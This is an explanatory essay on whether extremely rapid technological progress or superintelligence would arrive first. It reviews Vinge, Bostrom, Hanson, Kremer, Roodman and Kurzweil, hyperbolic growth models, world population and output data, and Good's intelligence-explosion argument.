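# How long rapid progress could last before superintelligence, and which would come first

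## Fast progress and superintelligence as two separate events

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances far faster than at any earlier time in history. Many writers instead use the word for the creation of minds, probably artificial ones, that are far more capable than any human mind. The two ideas usually appear together because each event might bring about the other. But they are separate events that could happen years apart, or one without the other, and writers disagree about which would come first. From here on, "Singularity" means the period of extremely fast progress, except where an author's own usage is the subject.

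### One word for two events

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word "singularity" into use in a 1958 tribute to the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. His account concerns the speed of technological progress and its effect on how people live, and does not mention superhuman minds.

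In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Ulam's passage and noticed that it doesn't mention superhuman intelligence. He thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge himself, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He did believe that superhuman minds would make progress much faster, but that would make them a cause of fast progress, which is still a separate event.

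In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. To have Vinge's idea examined properly, he invited 34 people to comment, including the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Thirteen people did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the argument on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

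Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2000) later republished a selection of the comments under the same title, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of them, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separated three things that people had been calling the singularity:

- Verticality: a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast. The name comes from the near-vertical line that such progress would draw on a graph.
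- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe in verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability, but it wasn't clear which of them belonged to the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true and unpredictability failed, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom thought this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

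In his reply, Vinge called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He reduced his position to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that progress after that would be harder for us to understand than past advances. Neither claim is about speed, so Vinge, the person most associated with the word "singularity", had largely left out what von Neumann and Ulam were talking about.

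Unpredictability doesn't affect which event comes first, because it concerns what people today can know about a later world. Bostrom also doubted that such a world would be wholly unpredictable. In his comment, he argued that the idea of unpredictability had become a mental block, and that some features of a world with superintelligence look predictable, for instance that the values of the superintelligence's creators would shape it.

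Confusion over the word "singularity" continued after the 1998 discussion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature. Some writers use the word for the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Sandberg complains that authors conflate things that probably happen in parallel but don't have to.

One of the models in his survey shows how superintelligence could arrive without a Singularity. In it, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. The machines start far below us, cross the fairly narrow range between the least and most intelligent humans, and keep improving at the same rate. People would probably experience the crossing as sudden, since we notice differences between human minds much more readily than differences between weak machines, but progress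 never accelerates. The model leaves out any feedback from smarter machines to the pace of research, which is what Vinge cared about, so it is evidence only that the two events can happen separately, not that they will.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

People who talk about accelerating technology usually mean exponential growth. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) describes this as growth at a rate proportional to the size already reached. It gives two examples: scientific knowledge, which had doubled every 10 to 20 years since the Second World War, and processor speed, which was doubling about every 18 months. Exponential growth adds more each year than the year before, but every doubling takes the same time, so the curve never becomes vertical. It can look vertical on a graph, but the point where it seems to turn upward depends on the graph's scale.

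Hyperbolic growth differs from exponential growth because each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows two quantities that both start at 1. The exponential one doubles every two years, while the hyperbolic one takes two years to double the first time, one year the second time, six months the third, and so on.

| Size reached | Years elapsed, exponential | Years elapsed, hyperbolic |
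|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |
| 1,048,576 | 40 | 3.999996 |
| Infinite | never | 4 |

The doubling times in the right-hand column (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on without end) add up to four years. The size after *t* years is 4/(4 − *t*), which has no finite value at *t* = 4. The two curves are close early on. They reach the same size after two years, and someone with only rough data from those two years could easily mistake one for the other.

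Both curves come out of a single equation, which Sandberg uses for the growth of knowledge:

$$X'(t) = g\,X(t)^{\varphi}$$

Here *X* is the stock of knowledge, *X′* is the rate at which it grows, *g* is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, *X* reaches infinity at a finite date. If φ is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

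Small changes in φ near 1 make a large difference. Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the previous one, so φ = 2 halves the doubling time each time, as in the table. With φ = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, which is still enough for the formula to reach infinity after about 30 years if the first doubling takes two years. With φ = 1, the doubling time stays constant, so the formula never reaches infinity.

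### Why a formula that reaches infinity is not a forecast

No real stock of knowledge, people or machines becomes infinite. In the table, the twenty-first doubling would have to take about one minute. Long before then, something the formula leaves out would slow growth, such as the time it takes to run an experiment or put up a building. Even exponential growth must end eventually. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, pointed out that a given volume of space with a given amount of energy can hold only a limited amount of information, and that a civilisation spreading at up to the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes.

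Human population is a case where this has already happened. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg summarises, a larger population produces more ideas and better technology feeds a larger population. Put the two together and population grows in proportion to its own square, which is the curve in the right-hand column of the table. Actual population growth departed from the hyperbolic pattern in the 1970s. One interpretation that Sandberg reports is that parents began to have fewer children and to invest more in each, a choice that appears nowhere in Kremer's equations. (The model contains no superhuman minds either. Ordinary people and ordinary inventions are enough to make the formula explode.)

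A model can fit the present well without holding for all time, so it would be a mistake to discard such models just because infinity is impossible. Sandberg criticises economists who do roughly that, choosing equations that cannot blow up and treating the choice as a matter of plausibility. He quotes a paper by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat a singularity in an equation as an idealisation that signals an "abrupt change of regime" in the real system. Vinge, who denied that anything would become infinite, used his metaphor in a similar way, to describe a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it.

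If a hyperbolic curve fitted to real data goes to infinity in, say, 2040, it is reasonable to infer that the present pattern of growth will end by about then. After that, growth might level off or settle at a much higher steady rate, but the formula can't be used to predict which.

No real curve is literally vertical, so calling progress vertical requires a threshold. In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a world economy that doubles about every two weeks, and remarked that people in earlier epochs might have found today's several doublings per lifetime just as preposterous. One way to state a threshold is as a pace multiplier, which is how many times faster progress is than in a stated earlier period. For example, people can check whether progress is ten times as fast as in the 2010s, whereas "extremely fast" is too vague to check.

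### Superintelligence and the gap

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A superintelligence could run on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community can do tasks that no individual could, but they don't qualify because they aren't intellects and they do worse than one brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

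Excluding organisations from the definition matters for the order of events, because if a large organisation counted, superintelligence would have arrived long ago. The words "practically every field" matter too. A system that outclassed every living mathematician but had poor judgement about people would not be a superintelligence, however much it sped up mathematics. AI could therefore cause a good deal of fast progress while still falling short of this definition.

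Vinge also distinguished a human-like mind that merely runs faster, which he called weak superhumanity, from a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years of a dog's experience without gaining a single human insight. It is debatable whether a very fast human mind would meet Bostrom's definition, and the answer could shift the date of superintelligence by years.

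Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion, a phrase from the statistician I. J. Good, is the rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that recursive self-improvement might cause. But if each round of improvement took longer than the last, as with φ below 1, AI could keep improving AI indefinitely without an intelligence explosion.

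The gap is the time from the start of the Singularity, when progress becomes extremely fast, to the arrival of superintelligence. If the Singularity started in 2035 and superintelligence arrived in 2038, the gap would be three years. If those dates were reversed, the gap would be minus three years. If either event never happens, the gap is undefined.

### The possible orders

In a 1998 comment (in Brin and colleagues), Bostrom called it an open question whether superintelligence or mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build almost anything molecule by molecule, would come first. With nanotechnology, engineers could easily make hardware more powerful than a brain, and superintelligence might follow within a few years. A superintelligence that came first should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Bostrom would not have called the years after nanotechnology alone a singularity.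 He expected progress in those years to be very fast by the standards of the day, but with huge design problems still to solve, so that several years would pass before most products came from the new machines. Someone with a lower threshold for "extremely fast" would say that the Singularity started when nanotechnology arrived, and that fast progress therefore came before superintelligence.

The two events could also happen at about the same time. This would occur if AI itself were the technology that was accelerating, and it surpassed the best human minds during its fastest period of progress.

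Vinge also took seriously the possibility that neither would happen. In his scenario, engineers fail to automate complex design work, hardware improvements level off, and people live through what looks like a golden age but is also the end of progress. In his 1998 reply, Vinge expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to end the same way, a gloomier guess than Bostrom's.

Most of the disagreement about timing is between three views. The first is that technology in general accelerates, and superintelligence is produced once progress is already rapid. The second is that AI systems only slightly smarter than their makers design their own successors, and these smarter systems cause the rapid progress. Sceptics of both views expect progress to speed up, perhaps by a lot, without its curve ever becoming vertical. Superintelligence could still arrive in that case, but there would be no Singularity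 for it to come before or after.

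## The view that rapid progress comes first and produces superintelligence

Technology was accelerating long before computers. Farming economies grew much faster than the hunting economies before them, industrial economies grew faster still, and neither change required better brains. Someone who gives this history the most weight will expect the next acceleration to happen the same way, through ordinary minds with better tools, more capital and more colleagues. Superintelligence would come later, so the gap would be positive. The evidence for this view is mostly long records of population and economic output.

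### World population and the year 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, because more animals compete for the same food. The Illinois group proposed that humans work the other way round. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population should be better at feeding and protecting itself, and its growth rate should rise with its numbers. The curve that best fitted the estimates was

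$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbolic curve described earlier: population doubles whenever the time left before late 2026 halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, and the formula's doubling time at five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

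The exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The curve was meant seriously, and it predicted population well for three decades before failing badly. For July 2026 the formula gives about 480 billion people, while Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts the real figure at 8.3 billion, growing by 0.83% a year.

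The start of the failure is harder to date. According to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the growth rate peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and has fallen by more than half since. But the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population slightly ahead of the curve in 1994. These dates are compatible because the formula implied growth of only about 1.6% a year in 1963, so the real population was pulling ahead of the curve and took some 30 years to fall back below it. The mechanism behind the curve had stopped working long before the totals showed it, so a growth curve that still fits may not be safe to trust.

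Cohen says the prediction failed because von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster did not believe in the doomsday and expected society to develop something like a thermostat for population. Von Foerster did discuss such a control, but his equation doesn't include one.

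A newer fit shows how much the critical date depends on the period chosen. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that the steep hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030, holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Population before 1700 follows a slower curve, which would not reach infinity until 3130. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Someone extrapolating from perfect data in 1690 would therefore have predicted a date about 1,100 years later than the steep curve gives, because a new technology was about to change the trend.

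After 2000, population falls below the steep hyperbola, and Yakovenko replaces the curve's rise to infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. That peak already looks too low, even allowing for his use of World Bank counts, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The United Nations (2024) projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

### Why more people might mean faster progress

Kremer's model of population and technology, published in 1993, gives an economic reason for this curve. In the version that Sandberg sets out, output *Y* depends on technology *A* and the number of people *L*:

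$$Y = Y_0\,(AL)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad A' = B\,L\,A$$

*Y*₀, *B* and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1. Because 1 − α is less than 1, output less than doubles if the population doubles and technology stays the same. In the second equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, on the reasoning that twice as many people have twice as many ideas and anyone can use a good one.

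Kremer then assumed that people in the past always multiplied until output per person fell back to subsistence. Better technology therefore produced more people rather than richer ones. Under that assumption, the growth rate of population is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of technology, which is itself proportional to population. The result is

$$L' = \frac{B(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,L^2$$

which reaches infinity at a finite date.

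Kremer tested the model by comparing the growth rate of world population with its size, using estimates that go back a million years. Sandberg reports that the two rose roughly in proportion for most of history, as the model requires. Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the densest population and the best technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regions rank in the same order by land area and probably by starting population, which makes the link between population and technology harder to dismiss as coincidence.

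The assumption about subsistence no longer holds. Rich people today have fewer children, so better technology does not automatically add inventors. Kremer's model is good evidence that ordinary people can cause acceleration, but it doesn't imply that the acceleration should still be happening.

### World output

Once families stop turning extra wealth into extra children, economic output is a better record of progress than population. World output accelerated for most of two millennia, then stopped accelerating about 50 years ago. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 0, using estimates that the economist Brad DeLong assembled. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100 and 40. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the one after that took 20, and the next took longer still.

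Robin Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a blend of three exponential economies (hunting, farming and industry) instead of a single smooth curve. Growth is steady within each mode and accelerates in the shifts between them. Sandberg gives the fitted doubling times as 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years, and notes that a hyperbola fitted the data worse. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) put the world economy's actual doubling time at 15 years, more than twice the fitted 6.3 years, so in his model the world was still partway through the change from farming to industry.

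These numbers allow a crude extrapolation. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 140 times faster again with industry. If another shift of that size followed, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Each mode had grown a few hundredfold, or eight to nine doublings, before the next one replaced it, and Hanson used this to estimate when another shift might happen. At 15 years per doubling, an industrial mode that began around 1900 would end between about 2020 and 2035.

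Hanson's abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. His June 1998 announcement gave a shorter period, about 50 years, and a much wider range of doubling times, from one month to four years. The wide range seems fair, since he had only two earlier shifts to learn from. An economy that doubled every four years would be remarkable, but many people would hesitate to call it a Singularity.

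By contrast, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) treats the acceleration as continuous. It uses estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, since 10,000 BCE. Its equation resembles the earlier one for the growth of knowledge with φ above 1, but adds random shocks, so it generates a range of possible histories rather than a single curve. A reader's summary beneath the paper gives the main result as a 50% chance that output reaches infinity before 2047. Roodman does not expect output to literally become infinite, and concludes that the range of possible futures is wide and includes collapse as well as explosion.

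The shocks matter because anyone can claim that a curve fits the data if nobody specifies how large the errors should be. Roodman made this point in a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, joking that one could even propose the Manhattan skyline as the true shape of growth. He also conceded that the historical data may be too poor for us to learn more from elaborate mathematics than from a verbal argument.

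In Hanson's model, growth comes in modes, so the slowdown since 1975 is unsurprising and the next shift could start without much warning. The slowdown fits less well with Roodman's model, in which acceleration is continuous, and has to be treated as a run of bad luck. Neither model predicts which technology would cause the next acceleration.

### Kurzweil's law and his dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the idea that progress was accelerating before AI existed and that this acceleration will produce AI. He calls his theory the law of accelerating returns. As Sandberg summarises it, evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. Success also attracts more resources, which raises the growth rate. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects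 a new method to replace it each time.

His equations are simple. Knowledge *W* determines the speed of technology *V*, and technology produces more knowledge, so *V* = c₁*W* and *W′* = c₂*V*. That gives exponential growth at the rate c₁c₂. Kurzweil then multiplies the production of knowledge by the amount of computing available, *N*, which he assumes grows exponentially on its own:

$$W'(t) = c_1 c_2\,N(t)\,W(t)$$

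The growth rate is now c₁c₂*N*, which keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last, but the curve still has a finite value at every date. Sandberg doubts the assumption that computing grows independently of knowledge. If knowledge also helped people build more computers, the same equations would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil considered faster formulas in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, but tentatively ruled them out because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

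Kurzweil's curve never becomes vertical, so he dated the Singularity from an estimate of computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly his estimate for all human brains combined. A trillion dollars of annual spending would then buy a billion times as much.

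Kurzweil defines the Singularity by the pace of change but dates it by the amount of machine intelligence. He puts human-level AI 16 years before the Singularity in 2045, and he expected machines to go well beyond human level soon after that. His forecast therefore probably has superintelligence arriving before extremely rapid progress, unless progress counts as extremely fast well before 2045. He supports the "rapid progress first" view only in that he expects ordinary technological acceleration to produce human-level AI.

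The historical evidence for Kurzweil's law is also weaker than it looks. The physicist Theodore Modis collected major turning points in evolution and history from various sources and concluded that complexity was about halfway through its growth. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major changes was doubling every decade. Modis objected to Kurzweil's method and to the assumption that the data points were independent. Sandberg adds that people remember recent events better and find them more dramatic, so a list of milestones tends to cluster near the present whether or not anything is accelerating.

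### Nanotechnology and ample hardware

Bostrom's 1998 argument relies on one powerful technology, nanotechnology, rather than on a law of history. Once nanotechnology had produced computers more powerful than a brain, researchers could get the software in two ways. They could use neural networks or genetic algorithms, which find a working program by training or selection, so nobody has to write it by hand. Or they could upload a brain by scanning it in great detail and running it as a simulation.

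His intuition was that search would succeed fairly soon, perhaps in as little as a few years, though he said there was no way to be sure. If search failed, the first superintelligences might be uploads of outstanding people running at high speed. They would be superintelligent only in the weak sense, although Bostrom later suggested that engineers might redesign an upload's architecture to make it better as well as faster. If uploading failed too, superintelligence would not arrive until someone solved the software problem, however cheap computers became.

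This is the clearest route by which rapid progress comes first, although Bostrom would not have called the years of nanotechnology alone a singularity. With a lower threshold for what counts as one, the gap would be the few years between nanotechnology and working AI software.

Nobody has yet built the machines that this argument requires, but chipmakers have supplied a great deal of computing power by ordinary means, so part of the reasoning can be tested. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain. His high figure, 10¹⁷, assumes 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5,000 connections carrying 100 signals a second at five bits per signal. (He rounded it down from 2.5 × 10¹⁷.) The low figure, 10¹⁴, comes from Moravec, who compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images and scaled the result up to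 the whole brain. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ |
| Doublings needed from 1997 | about 6 | about 16 |
| Date if speed doubles every 12 months | 2004 | 2015 |
| Date if speed doubles every 18 months | 2008 | 2024 |
| Supercomputers reached it | 2005 | 2018 |

Both dates fell within Bostrom's ranges, which is impressive for a forecast made in the 1990s. The estimates of how much computing power a brain requires are much less certain. The Blue Brain project aimed to copy the brain's cells closely, and Bostrom noted in 2005 that simulating a whole brain at the level of detail it planned would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 200 times his high estimate.

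Bostrom's software forecast was less accurate. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning methods by about 2012. He had some reason for optimism. For example, when experimenters redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part learned to respond to visual features. This suggested that the cortex uses a few general learning rules, which programmers could copy without knowing every detail of the brain.

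Bostrom thought backpropagation, a method that adjusts the connections in a neural network to reduce its errors, was less promising because training times rose steeply as networks grew. But developers use backpropagation to train today's largest models. Search did turn out to be the productive route, though it relied on a method he had expected to scale badly and succeeded without the advances in neuroscience he was waiting for.

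Bostrom's original paper set out a case for superintelligence by 2033. In March 2008 he clarified that he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by then, and that he had seen no major breakthrough towards general AI. The 2033 date hasn't passed, but his guess about the delay between hardware and software can be partly tested. If Moravec's estimate was right, adequate hardware existed in 2005, and superintelligence did not follow within a few years. The test isn't decisive, because few AI researchers could use the world's fastest computer, and nanotechnology would have provided far more computing power than the bare minimum. It does suggest that cheap hardware can exist long before anyone knows how to write the software for superintelligence.

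Bostrom also assumed no acceleration. Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, is ordinary exponential growth, and his forecast required only six to 16 more doublings. If this growth eventually supplies enough computing power for superintelligence, superintelligence could arrive without an earlier Singularity.

### Whether growth trends can date superintelligence

The history of farming and industry shows that growth can become a hundred times faster without anyone becoming more intelligent. Anyone who argues that only superhuman minds could cause another such change has to explain why the next one would be different. A comment on *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* describes the long-run data as an outside check on claims about AI, which seems about right. The data make another large acceleration less outlandish than it would look to someone who knew only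 the past century.

Past growth figures are a poor guide to the date of superintelligence because they don't measure intelligence. The two past accelerations show that fast growth can happen without superintelligence and need not produce it. Sandberg thinks data of this kind can probably neither support nor refute the idea of an intelligence explosion. The choice of which quantity to extrapolate is also a problem. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, the writer Alexander Chislenko recalled that people had first watched population explode, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. He suspected that we pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. If he was right, the curves of AI progress that people now extrapolate may also be about to peak.

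The dates are uncertain. Yakovenko describes a study in which Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the year when population would reach infinity. Each gave a curve close to a simple hyperbola, so data up to 2000 could not narrow the date to within 20 years.

The most serious difficulty for this view is that the process that used to accelerate economic growth no longer works. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, although growth in total output accelerated over the previous 10,000. Davidson argues that labour, capital and technology all used to increase when output did, because more output fed more people, who produced more output and more ideas. Falling birth rates ended that feedback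 loop, and AI could restore it if machines could do the work of people, because a richer economy can always build more machines. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly concludes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machine intelligence can replace human labour.

Hanson has modelled that replacement. In the version Sandberg describes, computers at first help human workers and then, as they become cheaper, take over their jobs. Growth becomes at least ten times faster, with the economy doubling in months, because factories can produce new workers far more quickly than families can. The model requires only that the machines be about as capable as people and cheaper, not that they be smarter or that research speed up.

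This preserves part of the "rapid progress first" view. Human-level AI could restart the old acceleration, and superintelligence could emerge from the much larger economy that followed. But AI would then be the cause of the rapid progress, so that progress would no longer be older or broader than AI. The gap between rapid progress and superintelligence would depend on how long machines stayed close to human level while the economy took off, and records of population and output contain no information about that.

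## The view that slightly smarter systems design their successors

A machine that can do any human job can also design machines. People who start from this idea expect AI to stay near human level only briefly. A system slightly better than its makers at designing AI would design a better system, which would design a better one still, and other technologies would advance faster once these systems started work on them. On this view, better minds cause the rapid progress, and the gap between rapid progress and superintelligence is close to zero. Its supporters argue from what intelligence can do and how quickly thinking can happen, and make little use of growth statistics.

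### Good's argument

In 1965 I. J. Good put the idea into a few sentences, which Vinge quoted in his 1993 essay. They amount to five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
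4. An intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

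Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine almost directly implies that such machines could design better ones, but it doesn't imply an intelligence explosion. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine that surpasses people at design should be able to design something better than itself, and so should its successor. But Good didn't say how large these improvements would be. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more capable, that one manages a 5% improvement, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine would design a better one, but none would ever be more than about 21% more capable than the first. Good also didn't say how long each design would take. If each machine took 30 years to design the next, the designs could keep improving without an explosion.

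The kind of machine that starts the process affects whether rapid progress or superintelligence comes first. Good's ultraintelligent machine is roughly what Bostrom later called a superintelligence, so if the process starts there, superintelligence comes first and the gap is zero or negative. But the argument relies only on the machine's ability to design AI. A system that designed AI slightly better than the best engineers could start the same series of improvements, even if it was poor at writing poetry or understanding people. AI would then improve quickly for a while before any system was a superintelligence, and the gap would be positive but short. Most later versions of the argument start with this more modest machine.

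### Vinge's analogy with evolution

Good explained why machines might keep getting smarter, but not why everything else should speed up. Vinge explained this with an analogy to evolution. Animals can solve new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which depends on some creatures surviving and others dying. People can simulate the results of an idea in their heads, so we solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Computers might run such simulations much faster than brains do, and Vinge expected the change to be as radical as the one that separated us from other animals. He also saw no reason why these faster minds wouldn't create still more intelligent ones in even less time.

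He thought that developments people had put a million years away would probably happen in the next century, and he asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the first superhuman mind appeared. He said he would be surprised if that mind arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machines would probably become self-aware only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. In that case the new mind would have spare computing power from its first day, which is one reason to expect a fast start.

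In his 1998 reply to Bostrom, Vinge used the same analogy to explain why he called verticality a plausible side effect of superintelligence. The analogy seems too weak to support more than "plausible". It has only one precedent, and that precedent is a problem for anyone who expects the two events to coincide. People with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so rapid progress came long after the better minds did.

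Vinge was less confident about the outcome than his 1993 essay might suggest. In mid-September 1998, during the open debate that followed the comments in Brin and colleagues, he ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet on them. The first was a very hard takeoff (an extremely quick rise from human level to far beyond it) in computing systems made of many small parts. The second was no Singularity at all (in his sense, no superhuman minds), because programmers never learn to manage complexity well enough. Two gentler possibilities tied for third. One was intelligence amplification, in which computers make people smarter. Vinge agreed that this might develop slowly, but thought it could be explosive once it happened. The other was "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually become something like a single organism, a takeoff that could be very gentle. Vinge recalled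 someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference saying that it had happened centuries ago.

### Whether faster processors mean faster progress

Hanson thought Vinge had not defended his boldest claim. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might build superhuman minds and transform their world over the next billion years. But Vinge suggested that the minds would appear within a few decades and the transformation would follow within a few years, and the analogy with evolution doesn't establish either timescale.

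To make the analogy testable, Hanson restated it as a claim that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster. If economic growth is a fair measure of progress, history seems to contradict this in two ways. Growth sped up greatly between a hundred thousand years ago and about a century ago, although human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Over the following century, processors became vastly faster, but the growth rate hardly changed.

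Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, answered Hanson on the Extropians list. He doubted that Vinge meant such a simple relationship. He argued that computers can run simulations that are not only faster but also larger and more detailed than anything a person can hold in mind. He gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten the world champion the year before and could look at billions of positions without error. He thought primitive simulations might make almost no difference, while better ones might make a great deal. Finney also said that many things affect the rate of progress, so powerful computers could still be one of them even though progress had accelerated without faster brains.

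He suggested that the computer age had brought no acceleration because computers still did too little of the world's thinking. In 1998, brains supplied nearly all the processing power on Earth. On existing trends, computers would supply most of it within a few decades, and might later have thousands, then millions, of times the processing power of all human brains. If computers' problem-solving methods were as good as ours, the world's problem-solving ability might grow by a similar factor.

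Hanson didn't think this was enough. If total computing power is what matters, and it keeps growing at its usual rate even when it dominates the economy, the economy would double about every two years. That is seven or eight times as fast as the 15-year doubling he had measured, and some people would call it a Singularity, but Hanson wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney had also suggested that ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could use them, so that economic growth would understate progress. Hanson replied that economies had long had more ideas than anyone could put into practice.

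Finney fairly defends Vinge by pointing out that computers did only a small share of the thinking. But then the history of computing up to 1998 couldn't confirm Vinge's view either, because that view can be tested only once machines do most of the work. Steady growth in computing gives only Hanson's two-year doublings, so near-vertical growth requires computing itself to accelerate.

### AI researchers who double their own speed

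The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described how that might happen in a 1985 article, *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, gave a short version in 1996 in *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that equally capable AI researchers, running on the computers they are improving, then take over. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. If this pattern continues, the times add up to four years, as in the hyperbolic column of the earlier table. Yudkowsky guessed that computers would match the human brain in about 2035, so the limit would come in about 2039.

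This calculation works only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one took twice as much thought as the last, the researchers' extra speed would only offset the extra thought required, and speed would keep doubling every two calendar years. The calculation also leaves out work that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as building a chip factory.

The calculation covers only speed, which matters for the order of events. After ten doublings, just under four years in, each AI researcher would think about 1,000 times as fast as a person but no better, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity. Chip design would therefore have become extremely fast before any mind better in kind than a human's existed. The gap might be short, because if redesigning the mind took 1,000 years of thought, these researchers could do it in one calendar year. But that assumes 1,000 years of ordinary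 human thinking would be enough, and Vinge's example of the fast dog gives a reason to question that assumption.

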